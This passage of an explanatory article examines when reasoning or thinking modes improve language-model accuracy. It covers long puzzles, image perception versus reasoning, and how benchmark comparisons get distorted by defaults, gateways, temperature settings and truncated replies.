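Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. At roughly 10 tokens per move, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so the limit falls between 12 and 13 disks. Yet most models failed before nine disks, and eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen corrected an earlier version of this calculation and now argues that models cut their lists short well before the limit, citing an output that contains a note about stopping to keep the list from getting too long. Stopping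 early could explain some of the failures and perhaps the shorter traces, but one output doesn't show how often it happened.

In a small number of trials, Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. The program is a standard textbook exercise, which a model can reproduce from memory. Writing it doesn't show that the model could carry out all 32,767 moves without a mistake.

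Scores can collapse like this without a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.995 and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.995 raised to the number of moves, which is 86% for five disks, 28% for eight and 0.6% for ten. Lawsen gives a similar calculation for tokens, but objects that it ignores a model's capacity to adapt. If errors accumulate this way, a model with a lower error rate per move would start to fail at longer puzzles.

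Later results fit that expectation. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on chains of logical relations of increasing length. Its accuracy was 20.6 points higher with low-effort thinking than with none. At medium and high effort, it was nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024 steps, about the number of moves needed to solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. At 2,048 steps and high effort, it was right 94% of the time on the original wording but only 65% on a logically equivalent one. None of those answers hit the output limit, so the limit doesn't explain the failures. They did, however, begin at lengths far beyond those in the Apple study, though the task was different.

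Mathematics provides stronger evidence against a general ceiling. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a complexity theory problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. Models that could not plan beyond a modest depth would not produce such proofs. But such research can use many attempts and outside checking, neither of which the Apple puzzles allowed, so the proofs don't show that a model can write out thousands of moves in one pass. A narrower version of the 2025 claim still holds. The models of that time made mistakes in long, exact procedures, and a longer trace did not reliably fix them.

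### What predicts a gain

Thinking helps most when the question contains the information the model needs and the answer depends on several steps, each building on the last. Competition mathematics is the clearest example, but it is also often used for reinforcement learning because its answers can be checked. Multi-step reasoning and checkable answers usually occur together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to the gain.

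Epoch AI compared pairs of models across its collection of benchmarks in 2025. Scores showed essentially no gain on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than five points on most of the rest. The benchmarks with little or no gain included a creative writing test and GeoBench, which involves identifying where a photograph was taken. But reasoning models did score higher on a test of open-ended idea generation, so tasks without a single right answer can still benefit.

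Two agentic benchmarks from October 2026 found different effects from increasing effort. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), where agents work through large collections of business data, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, and the last increase added 1.9 to 11.5 points. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), where agents design trading strategies, six of nine models scored best below their highest effort. Gemini scored 43.0 at its best effort level and 35.4 at its highest. Market returns are a noisy measure of an idea's quality, so part of that difference may be chance. Good reasoning may also help less when the data hardly predict the outcome.

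The possible gain also depends on how close the score already is to 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol's AIME score rose by just three points between low and xhigh effort, from 96.7% to 99.7%, but over 300 attempts that cut the number of wrong answers from 10 to 1. The same model gained 41 points between thinking off and low effort, where it had far more room to improve.

Older benchmarks can also hide a gain if their problems were in the models' training data, because a model can then recall an answer without working it out. When Shojaee and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same number of tokens, the thinking models had little advantage on MATH-500, a larger one on AIME 2024 and a larger one still on AIME 2025. The newer problems may be harder, although people did better on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one. It is at least as likely that the models had been trained on some of the older problems.

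A benchmark can also be too hard to show whether thinking helps. In one SyntaxBench task, the model must copy out the text between two numbered character positions in a document of several hundred words. The best model with thinking on got 6.75% right when given four solved examples, and most others scored at or near zero with or without thinking. Thinking might have brought some of their answers closer to the right passage, but exact-match scoring would not show it.

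## Does thinking help with questions about images?

Thinking helps most with image questions that take several steps after the model has read the picture, such as geometry problems. It helps less when the hard part is reading the picture, such as counting objects or telling which way something points, and in some tests it lowers the score.

### Reading a picture and reasoning from it

Perception means taking facts from an image by reading a label, locating an object, counting items, or telling colours and directions apart. Reasoning means working out something new from those facts. In the sales-chart question from the first section, reading the bars as 340 and 391 is perception, and calculating the 15% increase is reasoning.

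If an answer needs both, and mistakes in one are independent of mistakes in the other, then

P(correct) = P(reads the image correctly) × P(reasons correctly from what it read).

As an invented example, suppose thinking raises the probability that a model answers correctly, once it has read a chart correctly, from 60% to 95%. Overall accuracy then rises from 57% to 90% for a model that reads 95% of charts correctly, but only from 24% to 38% for one that reads 40% correctly. Apart from lucky guesses, better reasoning can't raise the second model's accuracy above 40%.

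This limit exists because the model works from visual tokens rather than the original image. It produces its trace *z* and answer *y* from P(*z*, *y* | *x*, *v*), where *x* is the question and *v* is the visual tokens. If shrinking the chart makes a bar of 391 and a bar of 381 produce identical visual tokens, the model is equally likely to write "391" for either, however long its trace. When both values are equally likely, it will be right at most half the time. It might still work out the number from something else in the picture, such as a printed total, but it cannot read the number from the bar.

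Thinking can correct many other misreadings, in which the visual tokens contain the detail but the model fails to use it at first. The tokens remain in the input, so the model can draw on them again as it writes its trace. For example, *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) includes control images in which one side really is 10% larger than the other. Claude Haiku picked the larger side 77% of the time with thinking off and 100% with thinking on, so the visual tokens must have carried the difference. Claude Sonnet was already right 99% of the time without thinking, so it had almost no room to improve.

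Researchers can test whether perception or reasoning limits a model by supplying the correct output of one and measuring how well the model does the other. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested 16 models on learning a visual concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. In some runs, the model received the correct attributes of every image as text, so it could not misread them. Ten models still scored only 0.46 to 0.69. All but one of the 16 could apply a stated rule almost perfectly, so the ten models' main difficulty was finding the rule. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in its family, reached 0.849 with correct attributes and 0.793 with perfect reasoning, so perception held it back at least as much as reasoning did.

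Models also often answer incorrectly after reading the relevant details of an image correctly. *When Depth Lies* (2026) asked models about scenes with mirrors, including whether an object was within reach and which action to take. GPT-5.4 failed 45.3% of these questions when it had correctly answered both a simpler perception question and a simpler spatial question about the same object, and 63.9% when it had missed a simpler question. Difficult scenes could cause both kinds of mistake, so the gap doesn't prove that misperception caused the extra failures.

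### Written steps help with geometry and hurt counting

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, tested whether writing out steps helps with 12 kinds of image task. Fourteen direct-answer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, answered the questions once when told to answer directly and once when told to think the question through first. The table shows the average change in score, in points, for the tasks with the clearest results.

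| Task | Change with written steps |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Comparing several images | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Locating an object from a description (visual grounding) | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

When a task involved several images, the models tended to describe each one in words and then reason from the descriptions. This is a good use of a trace because it turns a visual problem into a text problem. It does not help with counting in the same way. A model that writes "one mug by the window, one on the tray" still has to keep track of which mugs it has listed, because the text does not mark them in the picture. Jin and colleagues suggest more generally that the extra steps are unnecessary or distracting on perception tasks. On logic and algorithm puzzles, written steps tended to help larger models but often hurt smaller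 ones.

These figures measure the effect of a prompt on models without a thinking mode. Jin and colleagues also compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on. Five open-weight reasoning models scored only slightly higher on average, and the researchers attribute the small gains to reinforcement learning that concentrated on mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved much more, by 24.7 points on algorithm puzzles, so the small gains do not reflect a general limit on models that read images.

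To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers used another model, o4-mini, to split problems into sub-questions. Some required looking at the image, such as deciding whether two shapes are similar, and others required only text, such as solving an equation already taken from the diagram. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual sub-questions than on the text ones. Scores on the visual sub-questions also correlated more closely with scores on the full problems. On logic tasks, more than 80% of errors came from faulty reasoning about what the image showed.

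The paper's title comes from a pattern in the traces. Jin and colleagues cut each trace into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 label passages of visual and verbal reflection. Visual reflection casts doubt on how the image was read, for instance with a line about checking it again, and verbal reflection casts doubt on a step in the argument. Verbal reflection peaked around the middle of the trace, while visual reflection declined throughout.

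That decline is not necessarily a fault, since a person solving a geometry problem also studies the diagram first and does the algebra later. A second experiment is more worrying. The researchers covered the crucial part of each image with a mosaic, so the right response was to decline to answer. The reasoning models expressed more doubt of both kinds but still usually answered. Evidently, a model can write that an image needs another look without acting on what that look finds.

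The attention measurements fit the same account but are weaker evidence. As Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking wrote a long trace, it gave more of its attention to the trace and less to the visual tokens. Some of this shift would occur in any long trace, because the model divides a fixed total of attention among all earlier tokens. If it attended equally to every token, an image of 1,000 tokens with a 100-token question would get 91% of the attention before the trace began and 20% after 4,000 tokens of trace. A falling share therefore does not show by itself that the model has stopped using the image.

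### Why VisRes Bench points the other way

Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *VisRes Bench*, report that thinking helped every model they compared at all three levels of their test. The test has about 19,000 picture puzzles with four options each. At level 1, the model picks either the patch that completes a photograph or the original of a mostly covered photograph. At level 2, it fills the gap in a three-by-three grid of photographs by working out a rule about colour, number or direction. Level 3 combines several of these attributes.

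The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the first three models, each cell lists the score with thinking off and then on. For GPT-5, each cell lists the score at low effort and then at high effort, as the comparison doesn't include a run with thinking off.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 23.9 → 29.2 | 26.7 → 39.2 | 25.2 → 25.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.2 → 28.2 | 24.1 → 37.2 | 23.5 → 26.3 |
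| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23.6 → 31.2 | 28.3 → 46.8 | 24.0 → 31.4 |
| GPT-5 (low → high) | 31.4 → 32.6 | 47.0 → 49.8 | 32.9 → 34.4 |

The one exception is MiMo-VL's score at level 3, which did not improve. The gains are largest at level 2, where the model has to find a single rule and apply it.

Several differences could explain why Jin and colleagues found losses from thinking and VisRes Bench did not. The three open models in VisRes Bench scored 23 to 28% with thinking off, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so thinking could hardly have made them worse. The tasks also differ. Levels 2 and 3 of VisRes Bench are reasoning puzzles in pictures, and even level 1 involves comparing four candidates, which a model can do one at a time in its trace.

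Training is another possible explanation. The VisRes models had learned to think at length, whereas the losses on counting and grounding occurred when ordinary models were instructed to think. But training can't be the whole explanation, since the open reasoning models that Jin and colleagues tested gained little. The Qwen rows may also reflect differences in training as well as whether thinking was on, because Qwen3-VL's Thinking and Instruct models are trained separately. Prompting seems the least likely explanation. The prompts for VisRes Bench's main results specify which attribute to watch, and that hint should also help with thinking off.

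In later models, thinking seems to rarely reduce accuracy by much. On PatternEval, the image test described in the section on leakage, the effect of turning thinking on ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 15.7 points across 25 configurations.

VisRes Bench also shows how much perception limits the gains. GPT-5 scored 96% on grids where the photographs in each row share a colour, 61% where they share a number of objects, and 22% where they share a direction, although the three rules are equally simple. When Malagurski Törtei and colleagues asked about a single photograph from a grid, GPT-5 named the colour correctly 97.6% of the time, the number 94.2% and the direction 49.6%. Small errors also add up: if a puzzle required correct counts for all eight visible cells and all four options, a model that is right 94.2% of the time would get all 12 right only 49% of the time.

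The researchers then replaced the photographs with descriptions such as "3 blue globes". GPT-5 scored 85.0% on the text version of level 2 and 66.0% on the text version of level 3, more than 30 points above its scores with images. Raising its effort from low to high had added less than three points. Enlarging the images from 512 to 2,048 pixels a side raised its scores by 11.3 points at level 1, 6.2 at level 2 and 8.4 at level 3. These gains come from a separate run, whose level 1 scores start higher than those in the table, so they can be compared only roughly with the gains from effort.

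The researchers conclude that the problem is turning images into symbols, not logic. That is convincing for level 2, but at level 3 GPT-5 still got a third of the puzzles wrong when it didn't have to look at an image, so reasoning was also a substantial part of the difficulty.

### How trained thinking changes the use of an image

A thinking model does more than write longer traces about the same observations. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking models, from the same families where both existed, on three image and three text benchmarks. The main comparison covers 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and 15,282 responses, which GPT-4o labelled for signs of good and bad reasoning.

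Thinking models ignored relevant parts of the image in 36.0% of responses, compared with 47.4% for non-thinking models, but they described things that were not there in 24.7%, compared with 18.0%. With a longer trace, a model has more chances both to consult the image and to say something false about it. Thinking models recovered more often from inventing a detail, reaching the right answer in 20.8% of those responses, against 12.1% for non-thinking models. They recovered less often from neglecting the image, at 15.3% against 20.4%. A contradiction later in the trace can expose an invented detail, but there may be nothing in the trace to show that the model missed part of the image.

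To measure which habits go with correct answers, the researchers define the lift of a behaviour *b*:

Lift(*b*) = P(correct | *b* present) − P(correct | *b* absent).

Responses that made accurate claims about the image were correct 87.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for those that made inaccurate claims, a lift of 60.9 points. Merely mentioning what is in the image had a lift of −3.3 points, so frequent references to the image in a trace don't show that the model has read it well.

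The behaviours that thinking training increases most are not the ones with the highest lift. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21 to 55% of responses from thinking models and 3 to 15% of responses from the others, and its lift on image questions was 20.1 points. Expressions of doubt also became much more common, but their lift was −16.1, probably because models express doubt on questions that are hard for them. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had a lift of 72.2, but it was no more common in thinking models. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it assigned these labels, which may have made it more likely to rate confidence or visual claims favourably in responses that ended correctly. Lift also doesn't show whether a behaviour causes correct answers.

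Thinking models scored higher on four of the six benchmarks, for different reasons. On VisualPuzzles, which tests reasoning about pictures with little outside knowledge, they recovered from a mistake to reach the right answer in 23.0% of flawed responses, compared with 8.4% for non-thinking models. On MathVista (mathematics with images) and MMMU (university subjects with images), both groups recovered about equally often, but thinking models made logical errors in 32 to 45% of responses, compared with 53 to 55% for non-thinking models. On LogiQA2, a text-only logic test, non-thinking models scored higher, 58.4% to 54.1%, often by taking shortcuts that worked.

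Thinking also helped less as model size increased. On MathVista, the gap between the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL fell from 18.3 points at 2 billion parameters to 1.7 points at 32 billion, so the gain on a small model is a poor guide to the gain on a larger one from the same family. The larger Instruct model may already do enough reasoning in its visible answer, since the study used prompts that asked for written steps on benchmarks where such prompts were available.

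### Elementary questions that current models miss

The clearest recent evidence that extra thinking helps less with perception comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which measures how reliably models answer easy questions. The researchers started with failures that people had posted on social media, identified separate elementary skills, and wrote new questions for each one. Each question had to be easy for people, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from an advanced model. At least one of five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts.

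Each question then became part of a family of four close variants. The final set has 544 questions, some with images and some without. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and variants, they averaged 85.8%. Chance would produce much of this drop, because four independent answers at 96 to 98% accuracy are all correct only 85 to 92% of the time. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning improved scores far less on these image questions than on text and symbol problems.

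The 73% does not estimate how often models misread images in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues looked for weaknesses that recent models still had. The share also depends on how many of the questions involve images. Selecting questions this way is less of a problem for the finding about extra reasoning, because the text questions had to pass the same filter.

Counting remains especially difficult. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests visual perception, models' overall accuracy ranged from 24.0% to 65.6%, but their accuracy on counting ranged from only 4.6% to 27.5%. For 61.8% of the counting questions, none of the eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added gave a correct answer in any of three runs. The weakness persists in a group that includes GPT-6 Astra, whose thinking cannot be switched off, but these results do not compare thinking with direct answers.

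Some mistakes also persist across repeated attempts. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which presents a test by an AI company and the data firm Scale AI, includes a question about whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf shown in a photograph. They would fit in the existing gaps. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, none of which lets users turn thinking off, all answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. Trying again or taking a vote among several attempts would not have corrected them. Elorian chose the example to illustrate failures, so it does not show how common they are.

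Current models are good at some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, while people answered 87.2%. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, the model scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 also beat people on both kinds of question, at low effort. These margins are rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions, but the results contradict any general claim that models cannot judge a scene. Perception covers many abilities, so a model can estimate distances better than people and still miscount objects.

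### Cropping, zooming and drawing

An ordinary trace is limited to the visual tokens the model received at the start, but a model with image tools gets new ones each time it crops the original picture. Suppose a system has the same limit of 1,344 pixels a side as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and the user sends a scan of 5,376 by 5,376 pixels. The system shrinks the scan to a quarter of its width and height. A crop of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels enters at full size, with 16 times as many pixels as the same region had in the shrunken scan.

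Drawing on an image, such as adding an auxiliary line to a geometry diagram or marking each counted object, stores the model's own intermediate result where the model can see it later, much as a written trace stores a carried digit. It adds no information from the original image. Drawing could help with counting, where text alone doesn't show which objects the model has already included. A misplaced line or mark can also preserve a mistake.

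A model that has tools may not use them well. When Jin and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to use tools, it tended to choose text tools such as calculators over tools that would help it see the image. In one of their examples, by contrast, o3 zoomed in on a region hidden by a mosaic, found that the detail was missing and declined to answer.

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, examined whether models make real use of the images they create. They assembled 1,200 problems, including geometry, 3D scenes and robot tasks. To remove questions that words alone could answer, they gave a model a detailed caption in place of each image and discarded the problem if it succeeded in at least three of five attempts. Four models then worked through the rest under four conditions, all of which included some written reasoning:

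- **Text only:** the model reasons in words about the original image.
- **Plan only:** the model specifies edits, such as a crop or a line, but gets no new image.
- **Edited image:** a separate program carries out each edit and returns the result.
- **Corrupted image:** the program returns a plausible but wrong result.

| Model | Text only | Plan only | Edited image | Corrupted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
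| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Edited images gave the best accuracy only for o3, by 0.3 points. They lowered GPT-5.5's overall score by 5.6 points. Its geometry score fell from 81% to 46%, but it had already dropped to 60% in the plan-only condition, before any new image came back. More than half of the loss therefore came from having to plan edits in a fixed format. On intuitive physics questions, however, o3 improved from 63% to 75% with edited images.

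Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the key step in each attempt from 0 to 1. It rated the choice of edit at 0.96 or higher for every model, but the accuracy of the returned image at only about 0.6. The models usually chose the right thing to mark or enlarge, but the program often made the edit incorrectly. More accurate edits may not help much, however. Among attempts where the returned image received full marks, adding it to the plan changed the balance of right and wrong answers by only −1.2 to +0.9 points, depending on the type of problem. Human reviewers judged only 70.2% of the image accuracy scores fully reasonable, so the selection of these attempts is imprecise.

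Corrupting the edited images showed that the models do rely on them. In the two 3D categories, replacing the edited image with a wrong one lowered accuracy by an average of 13.6 points across the four models. In 3D scenes, the loss was largest when GPT-5.4 had judged that the model made full use of the edited image. Across the whole test, corruption changed between 32.7% and 54.2% of answers, though some would probably have changed on an ordinary second run. A model can therefore depend on an intermediate image without gaining from it, and a bad image can lower accuracy by more than a good one raises it.

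See2Think made models follow its own procedure, which they may not have been trained on. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), newer models chose their own approach to inspecting scientific images, using tools for viewing images and running code. The best, Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, answered 103 of the 161 tasks correctly in all three runs, for a score of 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both at max effort, scored 60% and 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Because these are different models, this doesn't show that Sonnet would do as well with fewer calls. Models often failed even after inspecting an image at length, and counting crops or tool calls would not reveal those failures.

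## How do comparisons of the two modes get mixed up or distorted?

Comparisons of thinking and direct answers go wrong when a score is labeled with the wrong mode, or when something besides thinking changes between the two runs. Both happen easily because defaults differ between models, software can drop a setting without reporting an error, and developers recommend different test conditions for the two modes.

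### The same request can run in either mode

Changing only the model name in a test script from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 can also switch the mode. According to Anthropic's migration guide for developers, if a request has no thinking field, Opus 4.8 answers directly and Opus 5 thinks. The difference between the two scores then combines the effect of a newer model with the effect of thinking.

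The switch can also lower a score. The script's output limit covers both the thinking and the answer, so a limit chosen for short direct replies may leave no room for an answer. A script that takes the first block of a reply as the answer may crash when Opus 5 returns an empty thinking block first, or it may save an empty reply that the scorer marks as wrong.

Setting both models to the same effort level does not ensure that they do the same amount of thinking. Anthropic changed how many tokens go with each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so "high" means a different amount of thinking on each. It advises developers to test the levels again.

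Even a correctly labelled thinking run can contain direct answers, because many current models skip the trace when a question looks simple. Suppose a model with thinking on writes a trace for 40 of 100 questions, and the trace raises its accuracy on those 40 from 50% to 80%. It answers the other 60 directly and gets 95% of them right whether thinking is on or off. Turning thinking on then raises its overall score by 12 points, from 77% to 89%, even though writing a trace raises accuracy by 30 points on the questions where the model writes one.

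Splitting the thinking run afterwards into answers with and without a trace gives a worse estimate of how thinking affects accuracy. In this example, answers with a trace are 80% correct and answers without one are 95% correct, which makes thinking look harmful. The gap arises because the model skipped thinking on the easy questions.

Models can also produce thinking when it is switched off. *Make No Mistakes*, an informal online experiment, asked Claude and GPT models to write small web programs from a one-line prompt. On two of the six tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its entire allowance of 128,000 output tokens on hidden thinking, although the experimenter had switched thinking off. The model's "between_tools" setting should have produced no thinking, because the tasks involved no tools. Each combination of model, task and setting ran only once, so the experiment can't show how often this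 happens.

### Settings that never reach the model

Many developers use a gateway, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to models from several companies. The gateway has to translate the thinking setting into each company's format.

In *Gemini 3 Flash*, a thread on the forum of the hosting company Vercel, the developer edgarhq (2026) reported that the model kept reasoning when called through Vercel's gateway, even though the requests asked for reasoning to be off or minimal. The replies contained no reasoning text, so anyone who looked only at them would have recorded them as direct answers. But the usage record listed reasoning tokens, and the replies took longer than when the same request went straight to Google. edgarhq had been sending both Google's own setting and the gateway's general one, and the gateway seemed to give priority to the general one. Another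 forum member suggested sending only Google's setting, which worked. It is unclear from the thread whether the gateway also translated the general setting wrongly.

Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* page, which documents the software company's tool for running AI agents, lists several losses of this kind:

- For xAI's Grok models and for Mistral models, the tool accepts a thinking setting but never sends it.
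- For GPT-5 mini, "none" only makes the tool leave the setting out, so OpenAI's default applies and the model still reasons.
- For older Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, the tool converts both "xhigh" and "max" to a budget of 32,768 tokens, so a comparison of those two levels compares identical settings.
- For local models, two of the programs that run them have no control for limiting reasoning, and ignore the value without a warning.

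When the thinking setting fails to reach the model, thinking usually looks useless. If a tester runs Grok once with thinking set to "none" and once with "high", and neither value reaches the model, the two scores will differ only by chance. The tester may then conclude that Grok gains nothing from thinking.

### Tables that mix effort levels

On the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at max effort, 55 at both xhigh and high, 52 at medium and 43 at low. The full set of tests used 54.3 million output tokens at max and 10.3 million at low. OpenAI's default is medium, so a customer who reads about the score of 57 and keeps the default is using a setting that scored 52. The 14-point difference between the same model's low and max settings is large enough to reverse many rankings between models.

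Published comparisons often test models at different effort levels. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently agents learn the rules of unfamiliar games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% at high effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% at max effort. The difference in effort settings is unlikely to explain this gap, because Opus scored higher with the setting that sounds lower and the two runs cost similar amounts, $20,700 and $25,100.

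The same article reports that Opus 5 at xhigh and GPT-5.6 Sol at max tied at 67 points on a coding index. The levels matter more here, because a change of one or two points would break the tie, and nobody can tell from these figures what Opus would score at max. Running both models at max would not make the test equal either, since the companies define their levels independently.

*Gemini Takes the Lead*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that some sources of test results for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview do not specify the reasoning setting. The article adds that requests to the model default to high, so high is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess for those results.

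The stated effort level can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally said that Fable 5 did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated business. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to high effort. The corrected result suggests that thinking beyond high effort didn't help, whereas the original suggested that more thinking kept helping up to the top of the scale.

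### Different temperatures and output limits

Two runs can be labelled correctly and still differ in more than thinking. Artificial Analysis says it tests all models under standardised, identical conditions, but two of its general settings depend on whether it classes a model as reasoning.

| Setting | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 0.6, unless the developer recommends another value |
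| Output limit | 16,384 tokens, or less if the model allows less | The maximum that the developer allows |

Temperature changes the probabilities from which the software picks each token. If token *i* has probability *p*ᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

At temperature 0, the software always picks the likeliest token. Suppose a model must choose between two one-token answers and gives the correct one a probability of 60%. At temperature 0.6 it is right about 66% of the time, and at temperature 0 it is always right. If it gives the correct answer only 40%, it is right 34% of the time at 0.6 and never at 0. Temperature 0 therefore raises accuracy on questions where the model gives the correct answer the higher probability and lowers it on the others. Its effect on a whole benchmark depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark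 contains.

A thinking model picks thousands of tokens before it answers, so the effect of randomness on its score is harder to predict than for a direct-answer model. Randomness can introduce a mistake into the reasoning trace. But if the model always picks the most likely token, a long trace can get stuck repeating the same passage, and a little randomness can stop the repetition.

The two output limits can be far apart. Claude Opus 5 can write up to 128,000 tokens, nearly eight times the 16,384 that Artificial Analysis allows non-reasoning models. This difference affects scores only if replies reach the lower limit. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K, with limits of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. Its replies averaged about 290 tokens at both limits, and quadrupling the limit changed seven final answers but corrected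 none. On harder questions, a direct-answer model that works through the problem in its visible reply could well pass 16,384 tokens, and the limit would then count against it.

Evaluators have good reason to test each mode at its recommended settings, because developers tune these separately for each mode and customers are likely to use them. For Qwen3, the recommended temperature is 0.7 with thinking off and 0.6 with thinking on, so a shared temperature would differ from the recommended one for at least one mode. The recommended cutoffs for excluding unlikely tokens also differ. A shared output limit low enough to suit direct answers would cut many reasoning traces short.

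Testers can't always choose the temperature. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 reject any temperature other than the default. Older Claude models require a temperature of 1 when thinking is on, and Docker's tool then ignores any other value without warning. A developer who uses this tool with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sets the temperature to 0 for both runs will therefore get 0 with thinking off and 1 with thinking on.

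When each mode runs at its recommended settings, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because each mode has its own temperature and output limit. A customer choosing between the modes needs this comparison of complete setups. A researcher who wants to know what the reasoning trace itself contributes would also have to measure how much the other settings matter.

### When replies run out of room

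A reply is truncated when it stops because it has reached the output limit. Suppose a thinking model would get 80 of 100 questions right with no limit. With a limit, 30 replies are truncated, including 20 that would have been right. The model scores 60% (60/100) if the tester marks truncated replies as wrong, but 86% (60/70) if the tester excludes them.

The true figure is 80%, so one rule understates it. The other rule, dropping the unfinished replies, overstates it because long replies tend to come from hard questions. In this example, the model would have correctly answered 67% of the questions it didn't finish, compared with 86% of those it did.

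Now suppose the same model scores 70% with thinking off and finishes every reply. Thinking actually adds 10 points, but it appears to lower the score by 10 points under the first scoring rule and to raise it by 16 under the second. The second figure also compares a score on 70 questions with a score on 100.

Verma measured how quickly truncation takes over. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on GSM8K as the limit rises, with everything else fixed.

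| Output limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Truncated replies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of replies finished, but accuracy was higher than that. The scorer must therefore have counted at least 18% of the truncated replies as correct, presumably because the model had already written its answer before it was cut off. Since a truncated reply can still contain an answer, testers need to check how the scorer handles these replies.

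Verma also ran the model at the 256-token limit with thinking turned on. The trace used all 256 tokens every time, leaving no room for an answer. The model still scored 8.4%, probably because the scoring program found some correct numbers in the unfinished traces. Verma warns against comparing this score with the 51.55% in the table. The 43-point difference comes from the token limit and doesn't show that thinking lowers accuracy.

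The same problem appears with larger models. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) tested GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort on binary addition. Between 3% and 25% of replies ran out of tokens, depending on how the numbers were written, and the researchers counted these replies as wrong. Excluding them would have raised accuracy at some problem sizes by up to 58 percentage points. The scoring rule can therefore determine whether the model appears to have mastered problems of a given size, although it did not change GPT-5's overall grade on any task.

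Truncation can also distort a comparison between two thinking models. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compared two training methods on small Qwen3 models and limited each trace to 2,048 tokens. When a trace reached the limit, the model had to answer from what it had written so far. On one multiple-choice test, this happened in 41.9% of traces with one method and 35.5% with the other. On a mathematics test, the shares were 25.7% and 12.5%. The researchers say their comparison therefore mixes answer quality with truncation rate, and they report it only as a description.

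Raising the token limit does not always help, because some unfinished replies would never have reached an answer. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) collected 45,000 replies from three models with a generous limit of 65,536 tokens, and only 31 replies hit the limit. In 25 of those, the last 4,096 tokens repeated in an exact loop, which in four cases was a single token, so it is fair to count these replies as failures. Halving the limit would have cut off only seven correct answers.

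At the highest effort levels, even the developer's maximum token limit can be too low. In *Make No Mistakes*, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 at max effort each spent the full 128,000 tokens on thinking in each of the six tasks and never began writing the required program. That limit was twice the 64,000 tokens Anthropic suggests as a starting point at that effort level. A score of zero on a benchmark run under these conditions would be accurate for that combination of task, effort and limit, but it would be a poor estimate of the models' programming ability.

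### A fixed limit hits long problems hardest

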